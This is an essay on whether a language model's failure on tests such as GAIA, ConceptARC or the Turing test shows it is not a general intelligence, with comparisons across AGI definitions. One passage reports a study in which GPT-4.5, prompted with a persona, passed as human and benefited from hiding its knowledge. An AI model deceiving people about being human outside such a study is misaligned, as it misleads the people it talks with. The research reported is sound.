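# Whether failing a test shows that a language model is not a general intelligence

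## General intelligence, tests and what counts as failing

General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that ability, and most people who use the term mean a machine at about the human level. They disagree on how wide the range has to be and how well the machine has to perform. People often argue that an existing system is not an AGI because it fails a test that ordinary people pass. They usually make this argument about GPT-4, a language model that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023.

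The meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remains unsettled even though systems have improved. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era." Days before, according to the Hindustan Times report *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the principles OpenAI published that April as putting less weight on AGI than its 2018 Charter.

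### How people test a language model

Developers make a language model by training a program to predict the next word in a very large quantity of text, then training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers compare these models mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred arithmetic problems with one point for each correct final answer. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because anyone can rerun them easily and every system gets the same tasks. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

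A test's harness is the software that controls what the model sees, what it may remember from one step to the next and which tools it has. The harness can change a result a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. The second harness let the model keep its own reasoning between moves and the standard one did not, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare crediting the model with such a gain to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, tools included, partly because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together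 and partly because people will use the whole system.

A score also has to be compared with something, usually a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the machine. The choice of group affects what the comparison shows. For example, a model that beats the average adult at translating Portuguese has mostly beaten people who cannot read Portuguese. Somebody also has to set a pass mark, which might be the score of the average person, the score of a good professional, or a perfect score. Whether a model "failed" therefore depends on the choice of baseline and pass mark.

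### Four definitions of AGI

The best-known definition is economic. In its Charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into breadth across kinds of work and the autonomy to do it without a person directing each step. A system fails if people still do better at a large share of paid work, or if it needs constant supervision. No single puzzle could show whether a system meets this definition, because the definition covers most economically valuable work. A result like Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench is more relevant, since the benchmark tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps, but a completion rate alone does not show whether people would have done better.

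Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, credit the economic definition with providing a yardstick and focusing on what a system does rather than how it does it. But they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear economic value. The definition also seems to require that someone deploy the system, which law or custom may prevent even where the system could do the job.

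A proposal from Google DeepMind separates depth from breadth. Depth is how well a system performs compared with people, or with adults who have the relevant skill at levels above the lowest. Breadth is either narrow, meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in September 2023 |
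|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

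Under this scheme, a system falls short of a given level of AGI if there are "several tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". In a footnote, Morris and colleagues decline to say what percentage of tasks a system must perform adequately. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100, since individual people also perform unevenly and remain generally intelligent. They don't specify a set of tasks either, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Two people could therefore accept the scheme and still disagree about whether a particular failure counts.

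Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC tests, argues that skill at a task shows little about intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of practice. His example is a lookup table that stores situations with a suitable action for each and handles a new situation by using the action for the nearest stored one. With enough data, the table would master any video game without getting better at learning anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills: how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skill across a range of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it has met before. *ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

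Under that definition, a system fails when it needs far more practice than a person to reach the same skill at a task that neither it nor its developers anticipated. Success or failure at a familiar task is weaker evidence. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher Musser interviewed in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, makes a related objection. Present models need to take in something like the entire internet, whereas he thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would learn better.

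Under the remaining definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), AGI is an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores a system on ten broad abilities taken from a standard theory of human cognition, each weighted at 10 percent, and reserves the name AGI for a score of 100 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A system that lacks even one ability fails, however well it does on the others, so this rule is much stricter than that of Morris and colleagues.

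### One system, four verdicts

Suppose a system proves theorems as well as the best mathematicians and does most desk work better than the people paid to do it. Someone then invents a card game, explains the rules to the system and plays fifty hands against it. The system plays the fiftieth hand as badly as the first.

A system that has trouble learning a new card game may well be an AGI under the Charter definition, because hardly anyone earns a living by learning card games. That conclusion is harder to defend if the system has the same trouble with a new tax form, since much paid work consists of learning how a particular client or office does things.

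Morris and colleagues set a pass mark below 100 percent, so a system that has trouble only with card games could still count as general. But they call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, so if the system fails the card game because it lacks that ability, it counts as narrow.

Chollet would count the fifty hands as better evidence than the theorems. The mathematics might reflect an ability to learn or a very large supply of worked proofs, and we cannot tell which from the system's proofs alone. The system did not learn the card game, which comes closer to measuring learning because it is new to everyone.

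Hendrycks and colleagues would give the system a percentage score. It would get full marks for mathematics but lose points for storing new memories and for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes working out unstated rules from feedback. If it did everything else perfectly, it would score between 80 and 100 percent, far above GPT-5 but still short of AGI.

If the system could do only the mathematics and none of the desk work, the disagreement would mostly disappear, because the system would be narrow under all four definitions. The definitions lead to different conclusions about systems that do a great many things well but fail at something simple. Language models are such systems, which is why people debating the argument from failed tests so often talk past each other.

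### General, human-level, human-like

Some of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether a system is general, whether it is at the human level, and whether it thinks the way people do.

A system's generality is separate from its level of ability. Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues on this ground that AGI arrived years ago, with language models. Predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that can do it can attempt tasks it wasn't directly trained for. Morris and colleagues reply that AGI also requires reliability, so a model that can write code or do sums but often gets them wrong does not qualify. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about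 whether the definition of "AGI" should include a level of ability at all. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

Morris and colleagues deliberately leave human-like thinking out of their definition of AGI. A system need not understand things as people do or be conscious, so long as it can do the tasks. But whether it thinks as people do still matters when interpreting a test. Chollet gives the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and the same general ability would have let them learn many other things. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, did not acquire its skill the way a person does, so its skill did not imply that it could learn other things. Failures call for the same caution. A person who could not learn a simple card game after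 fifty hands would probably struggle with much else, but someone would have to check whether the same is true of a machine.

### Whether anything has general intelligence

Chollet holds that general intelligence is a spectrum, "not a binary property", and that a system has more or less of it over a stated range of tasks. The discussion so far has instead treated generality as something a system has or lacks. Morris and colleagues grade performance in steps but classify breadth only as narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this two-way classification in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality.

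If generality is a matter of degree, humans are not fully general. Chollet compares the mind with the body. A very fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, which is far more than evolution prepared humans for, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People find the shortest route through a small set of points almost perfectly, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They solve puzzles easily in two dimensions, with effort in three and hardly at all in four.

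Some researchers say that general intelligence does not exist. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can work against each other. In her example, the quick changes in young children's minds make them fast learners but poor planners. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, reaches the same conclusion because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. People who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying factor, called *g*. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, replies that the tests reflect what a culture happens to value and teach at the time.

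If Gopnik and LeCun are right, GPT-4 is not a general intelligence, but neither is any person, so a failed test cannot show that GPT-4 lacks something people have. Their arguments seem strongest against the idea of a mind that can do everything. They are much weaker against the claim that some minds can do or learn a wider range of things than others, and Gopnik herself compares children and adults in roughly this way. Chollet accepts that human intelligence is specialised but keeps the word "generality" for the ability to handle new tasks across the range of human experience. Most people who say that a model is not general appear to be making a similar comparison with people.

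There are two claims to examine. The first is that failing a test which ordinary people pass shows that a model is not general. The second, which defenders of the models often make in reply, is that tests people pass and models fail are becoming hard to build. The claims are independent, because how hard it is to find a test that models fail doesn't determine what a failure would show.

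## The argument that GPT-4 is not AGI

Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a paper announcing "sparks" of general intelligence in the model. In the same period, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, published a list of things it still did badly. Later that year, two groups of researchers measured the gap between GPT-4 and ordinary people.

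### The claims for generality

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, describes dozens of very different challenges, several of which Eisenstein recounts in *A test of artificial intelligence*. GPT-4 wrote proofs of theorems in the style of Shakespeare and navigated a virtual map from written instructions. In the best-known task, the researchers asked it for code that would draw a unicorn. They then altered the code heavily, removing the horn, and asked GPT-4 to restore the unicorn. To do that, it had to work out which shapes formed the head and where a horn would sit, and it succeeded. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems".

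"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" made a more modest claim than its reputation suggests, calling GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of AGI. It reported that GPT-4 could not solve a Sudoku puzzle, had no long-term memory and could not plan ahead before it started writing. GPT-4 also made mistakes in short calculations, such as adding two products of single-digit numbers, though it did better when it wrote out the steps. Bubeck and colleagues traced much of this to the way a language model writes. It produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time and cannot go back to revise, so if the result comes first, the model has to give it before working through the steps.

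Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Eisenstein that the experiments were not reproducible, because outsiders did not know exactly which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. This matters for a claim about reasoning because GPT-4 was trained on a large part of the internet, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its training data included something close to a given task. The unicorn test also had no human baseline or pass mark, so readers had to judge the result for themselves.

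In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a bolder claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine Noema. Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford who used to direct research at Google. The essay lists five ways in which the leading models of the day were general: they covered any topic that people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, could in principle handle any kind of input, worked in dozens of languages, and could learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. The essay treats the last of these as the most important because it lets a model do things its designers never thought of.

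Agüera y Arcas and Norvig knew that these models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. They compare them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic one. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its operators could program it with loops and conditions, which made it general in a way earlier machines were not. They argue that a model can likewise be general and still have many flaws, and that fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would take a superintelligence.

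They give four reasons why most commentators would not call the models AGI: distrust of the available tests, attachment to rival theories of intelligence, a wish to keep something special for humans, and worry about the economic consequences. They share some of the distrust, because they accept that a model which passes a law exam often can't do much else that a lawyer does, while a person who passes it usually can. But they say nobody should object to how a system was built if it passes a well-constructed test. They call it useful work when critics produce new tests that models fail, and suggest waiting a few weeks before drawing conclusions.

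That treats passes as significant evidence and failures as temporary. The ENIAC comparison gives this some support, but less than it seems to, because ENIAC was general in a definite way that anyone could check. The essay's closest equivalent is its claim that the models could "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in words and measure the result. This claim is definite enough to test, and two studies that appeared the following month are directly relevant to it.

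### Musk's lawsuit

Early in 2024, Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company and alleged, among other things, that GPT-4 was already AGI. His complaint described AGI as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". The label mattered legally because, according to the complaint, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. The allegation looked weak under the definition in OpenAI's own Charter, because GPT-4 did its best work with a person guiding it closely, and nobody had shown that it outperformed people at most paid work.

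No court decided whether GPT-4 is AGI. Musk withdrew the complaint in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. The case went to trial in 2026, and a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged breach of a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal and complained that the jury "never actually ruled on the merits of the case", according to Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late*.

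### The failures that critics pointed to

Marcus, in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, called the model both amazing and a failure. He granted that it did astonishingly well on the standard American admission tests for universities and law schools. But it made things up, even when Microsoft connected it to current search results. It also handled unusual cases badly and knew little about recent events without costly retraining. He thought that nobody could rely on it to guide robots or scientific research. He also objected that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, so outsiders could not explain its successes or predict its failures. He agreed with Yann LeCun that the model was an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI.

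Marcus (2023) responded to the Noema essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placing it in a long line of premature announcements. His example was the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who apparently thought in the 1960s that a summer's work would solve computer vision.

Most of Marcus's complaints concern reliability, but a list of complaints doesn't measure how often the model went wrong or how often people would have gone wrong on the same tasks. His complaint about secrecy is more about OpenAI's conduct than GPT-4's abilities. Other critics made stronger claims on similar evidence. Eisenstein cites Konstantine Arkoudas, an AI researcher who called GPT-4 "utterly incapable of reasoning" after it did badly on 21 challenges. Those failures are a reason to doubt that GPT-4 reasons well, but they can hardly show that it never reasons.

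*GAIA* (2023), the first of the two November studies, properly compared models with people. Language models were doing well on professional exams that most people would fail, so Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues wrote 466 questions that someone might give an assistant and that are simple for people, if sometimes tedious, but hard for machines. An easy one is how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. A hard one uses a NASA photograph of two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. The task is to name the member of that astronaut's training group who spent the least time in space, leaving out anyone who never flew, and to give that time in minutes.

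Every question has a single short answer, so a program can do the marking. The researchers kept 300 of the answers secret to make it harder to train a model on them. People took about 6 minutes over the simplest questions and 17 over the most complex, and they got 92 percent right. GPT-4 got 15 percent right with the help of plugins, which were add-ons that gave it abilities such as browsing the web. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper on a later assistant, breaks down the scores on the 300 secret questions:

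| Percent correct | Level 1 (up to about 5 steps) | Level 2 (about 5 to 10 steps) | Level 3 (any number of steps) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| FRIDAY, a 2024 assistant built on GPT-4 | 40.9 | 20.1 | 6.1 | 24.3 |

The second row means little, because GPT-4 alone couldn't open a web page. The third is a fairer test, though it favors GPT-4 in one respect, because a person picked suitable plugins for each question. The fourth suggests that the harness caused part of the failure, because GPT-4 scored about ten points higher with a better harness than it had with plugins. It was still 67 points behind people, on questions that are easy to state in words and have definite answers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models were competent at nearly any task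 of that kind.

The second study used puzzles of the kind Chollet invented for his ARC tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Language models of the time solved about 10 to 12 percent of Chollet's puzzles, but people find many of those difficult too. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore wrote an easier set around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with 30 test grids for each. People solved 91 percent of the 480 test grids, and GPT-4 solved 25 percent at best.

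Two obvious objections to that result were that the instructions to GPT-4 had been very brief and that it had received each grid as rows of numbers, while people saw coloured pictures. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) addressed both in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions and a worked example, and allowed it three guesses at each grid, as people had been. Its score rose to 33 percent. It scored highest, at around 60 percent, on puzzles about the top and bottom of a flat scene, and lowest, at 13 percent, on puzzles that required extracting an object from a grid.

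They then gave the 48 simplest puzzles as pictures to GPT-4V, the version of the model that accepts images. The original study had used these puzzles to check that its human participants were paying attention. People, who also saw pictures, solved 95 percent of them, while GPT-4 solved 69 percent as text and GPT-4V solved 25 percent as pictures. GPT-4V did worse partly because it could not reliably read the grids, which is a different weakness from failing to work out the rule.

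A program that had won an earlier competition on Chollet's puzzles solved 52 percent of the full set and 81 percent of the simplest puzzles, well ahead of GPT-4. It worked by searching through combinations of hand-written operations on grids, and it could do nothing else. Since the narrower system scored higher, the scores don't rank systems by generality. A low score may still be evidence that a system isn't general, if any general system should be able to score higher, and critics of GPT-4 used its low score this way.

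### "A significant chunk of humans"

In a 2023 online discussion, a commenter defended GPT-4 against such comparisons, writing that no testable definition of general intelligence exists that GPT-4 fails and "a significant chunk of humans wouldn't also fail". The comment seems to come from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and it spread elsewhere mainly because people reposted it to mock it. One of them answered that the same had been true of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with very simple rules. Another thought the commenter should have concluded that general intelligence is a meaningless idea.

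The reply works well against demanding tests such as the bar exam, because most people would not qualify as general intelligences if they had to pass it. But it is weak against the simplest grid puzzles. Each participant in the human study got three of these puzzles as a check, and only 12 of 482, about one in forty, failed two or more. If GPT-4's mistakes on these puzzles fell at random, it would have failed the same check between a fifth and a quarter of the time. The participants were paid online workers, so they do not represent everyone, but "a significant chunk" seems wrong for this test. GAIA also counts against the reply, since non-experts averaged over 90 percent on it.

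Only the reply's demand for a definition still stands. Neither study defines general intelligence, and a test doesn't define it just because GPT-4 does much worse on it than nearly everyone. Someone still has to explain why a general intelligence must be able to do what the test requires.

### The argument in numbered form

With T standing for whichever test a critic prefers, the case against GPT-4 runs as follows:

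1. A general intelligence would pass test T.
2. T was a fair test of GPT-4.
3. GPT-4 failed T.
4. So GPT-4 is not a general intelligence.

The second premise is needed because even a general intelligence can fail an unfair test. For example, a capable person would fail GAIA without a web browser. So the first premise has to mean that a general intelligence would pass T when tested fairly, and on that reading the conclusion follows from the premises.

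Mialon and colleagues come closest to asserting premise 1 when they write that the arrival of AGI depends on a system being as robust as the average person on questions like theirs. Mitchell and colleagues conclude only that neither version of GPT-4 had developed robust abstraction at a human level. To reach (4), a critic must add that general intelligence requires such abstraction. Mitchell and colleagues might accept that, since they call it fundamental to robust generalisation, but the puzzle scores don't establish it. Marcus's list hardly fits this form of argument, because most of its items have no pass mark. A critic can also add up scores on many abilities instead of relying on a decisive test, as Hendrycks and colleagues later did.

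Premise 3 is the most secure. GPT-4 scored far below the human average on both tests, so it would fail with any pass mark near that average. Premise 2 is open to more doubt, though the researchers tried to be fair. GPT-4 had web access on GAIA, and on the puzzles it had fuller instructions, a worked example and, for the simplest ones, the choice of text or pictures. Mitchell and colleagues concede that another prompt might have worked better. But their improved prompt raised GPT-4's score 8 points above its best earlier result, which still left it 58 points below the human score.

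Defenders therefore mostly disputed premise 1. The ENIAC comparison challenges it by separating generality from good performance on any particular task. The reply about a chunk of humans also challenges it, because if many people fail T and are still generally intelligent, passing T cannot be a requirement. This reply depends on how many people fail, which researchers can count. The ENIAC comparison would apply even to a test that everyone passes, but it requires a notion of generality with little or no minimum level of performance, and most definitions of AGI in common use include a minimum.

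### Later models on the same tests

Scores on GAIA rose quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 language models on it. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, came first with 64.8 percent, and GPT-5 scored 62.8 percent. The harness mattered here as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 37.0 percent in one harness and 64.2 percent in another, although the better run also used a higher reasoning setting.

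These figures aren't exactly comparable with GPT-4's because they come from 165 public questions, whose answers had been online since 2023. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, may therefore have raised the scores. Even if we take the figures at face value, the best models of 2025 had closed only about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and people.

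The change was larger on the grid puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) ran the same 480 test grids on o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. On the first attempt, o3 solved 77 percent of the grids when given them as text, and people solved 73 percent. Earlier studies reported 91 percent for people because they allowed three guesses.

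These puzzles had also been public since 2023, so contamination of the training data could explain some of the gain. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem with 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. They tested only models that anyone can download, and the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the answer grids right. The new puzzles may differ in difficulty from the old ones, but a score that high on new material makes it unlikely that later models had simply memorised the old set. However, each new puzzle has ten test grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. A solver who has grasped a rule should be able to apply it to all ten grids, so these models either missed the rule fairly often or applied it carelessly.

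Beger and colleagues also gave o3 the test as pictures instead of text, as people had taken it. o3 solved about 6 percent of the grids, or 29 percent when it could write and run programs to analyse the images. So a critic who insists on the human format could still have said in 2025 that language models fail the test.

The researchers also prompted each model for the rule it had used. About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 percent for people. However, the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of people's rules. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. The rule from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was to sort the objects by size, then by the number representing their colour, and remove the first two. This fits the examples, but a person looking at colours would be unlikely to think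 of it.

GPT-4's failures still count against it, despite the later scores. In 2023 it solved a third of a set of easy puzzles, while people solved nine tenths, and it could not do everyday research that non-experts did reliably. Those were real shortfalls, whatever we call the ability it lacked. But the later scores do undermine the conclusion some critics drew from these failures, that the whole approach was limited. Marcus told Eisenstein in 2023 that "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Two years later a language model had outscored people on the text version of one test, and others had closed most of the gap on GAIA.

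The critics can fairly answer that o3 was more than a larger GPT-4. When Beger and colleagues ran the puzzles on GPT-4o and two other models without the extra training in reasoning, all three scored far below o3. This fits the *Sparks* paper's finding that GPT-4 did sums better when it wrote out the steps first. Marcus said in 2023 that the field needed new ideas, and training models to work through a problem before answering may count as one. On that view, GPT-4's failures revealed a limit on models that answer straight away, but developers overcame it while still building language models.

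Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a later commentary in *Nature* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". They say the conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and stop judging systems by whether they think as humans do. Since their argument is based on newer systems, someone can accept it and still hold that the critics of 2023 were right about GPT-4.

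## Passing as a necessary condition for general intelligence

The case against GPT-4 starts from the premise that a general intelligence would pass a given test if someone tested it fairly. This makes passing a necessary condition for general intelligence, so anything that fails a fair test isn't a general intelligence. By contrast, anything that meets a sufficient condition qualifies, but something that doesn't meet it may qualify in another way. Being a square, for example, is sufficient for having four sides but not necessary, because other shapes have four sides too.

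Failing a test shows that a system is not a general intelligence only if passing is necessary for general intelligence. If we know only that every system that passes is a general intelligence, a system that fails may be one too, just as a shape that isn't a square may still have four sides. People easily forget this because the Turing test is usually discussed as though passing it were both necessary and sufficient for intelligence.

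### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to pass for a woman. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what is now called the Turing test, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

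Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but he answered that we need not worry about it if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well.

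That answer covers only machines that pass. If a machine fails, the objection still applies in full, because the machine may have failed only by thinking differently from a person. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives a total 100 too low. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would be easier to identify as a machine. Turing was also cautious about passes. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and offered the game as a replacement.

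A language model passed a Turing test in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen 2025). The study recruited 284 students and online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose the one they thought was human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of its games when it was instructed to play a 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, kept most answers under five words and did not pretend to know much about the world. With only a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games.

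The result did not settle whether GPT-4.5 was intelligent, partly because interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The few who judged a player human because it didn't know something an AI would know tended to be right. Hiding some of its knowledge therefore helped a model. The scores also matched ability poorly. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 percent of its games, while GPT-4o, a far more capable system, won 21 percent when given only the basic instruction.

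Jones and Bergen reject the idea that GPT-4.5 won through simple tricks alone, since in every game it had to seem more human than an actual person. That is a reasonable point about how well it imitated people, but they also describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

The same results are even stronger evidence against the idea that passing is necessary. GPT-4.5 passed or failed depending on a paragraph of instructions, which can hardly have given it general intelligence or taken it away. People also fail the test. In an earlier experiment with one conversation at a time, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real people only 67 percent of the time. The figure for people was 66 percent in a similar online study, *Does GPT-4 pass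 the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023). If passing were necessary for general intelligence, about a third of the human players would have lacked it.

### French's seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) built a broader argument on the same weakness. He accepted that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but objected that almost nothing except a human could pass.

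He imagines an island whose people know of no flying animal except the seagull. Two philosophers there try to define flying and fail. Moving through the air is not enough, because a thrown pebble does that, and neither is staying aloft, because clouds do that. So they decide to watch a real seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, run any experiment they like, and certify the machine only if they can never tell the two apart. This test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers tell inventors that "Failing the Test proves nothing", because they wanted a test that only a true flier could pass and did not care how many true fliers failed it.

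French thought the Turing test was just as narrow because an interrogator could ask what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on associations that people form without noticing. For example, the interrogator could ask how well the made-up name "Flugblogs" would suit a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" a child's teddy bear. Most English speakers find the cereal name awful and the bear's name rather sweet. The interrogator could put fifty such questions to a group of people the day before the test, then identify as human whichever player came closer to their average answers.

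French also imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Riding a bicycle, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor would be different for it, so it would form different associations, and enough questions would reveal the difference. Yet nobody thinks that intelligence depends on where someone's eyes are. A decade later, in *Peeking behind the screen*, he called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence.

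French's prediction that a machine would need to live a human life to pass is open to doubt. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, claimed that a program with no body could answer subcognitive questions using statistics about which words occur together on web pages. A rebuttal, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, argued that the program got even simple ones wrong and that a clever interrogator would still detect it. GPT-4.5, which also has no body, fooled most of its interrogators, though they mostly chatted and did not use French's methods. But the seagull argument doesn't depend on the prediction, because even if many machines can learn to pass for human, a machine's failure to do so shows only that people can tell it apart from a human.

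A critic of GPT-4 can answer that GAIA and the grid puzzles are not imitation games, because a correct answer is correct however the solver found it. This makes them better tests of intelligence than Turing's, but the problem remains because people chose tasks that people find easy. Suppose the islanders gave up their radar screens and asked each machine to pick a fish out of the sea. A jet would fail, even though nobody had asked it to resemble a seagull. If they asked it to cross the bay without touching the water and it failed in good weather, they would have a much better reason to say that it couldn't fly. The second failure is more serious because crossing the bay is much closer to what "flying" means. Ease for a seagull can't explain the difference, because a seagull finds both tasks equally easy.

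### A test that people failed

We can check the premise against a test that people failed and another species passed. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, trained six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. They then showed five numerals for a fraction of a second before covering them with white squares, and each participant had to touch the squares in the same order from memory. Guessing would succeed about once in 120 attempts. The researchers compared two of the chimpanzees, a young male called Ayumu and his mother Ai, with nine university students.

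The shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, leaves hardly enough time to move the eyes once. *Chimp Champ*, in Science News, reports that Ayumu still got nearly 80 percent right at that exposure, while the students got only 40 percent. Ayumu did about equally well at all three exposures, but the students got worse as the exposures got shorter. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees had an extraordinary memory for numerals, better than that of adult humans. The claim spread widely, but nobody took it to show that people lack general intelligence.

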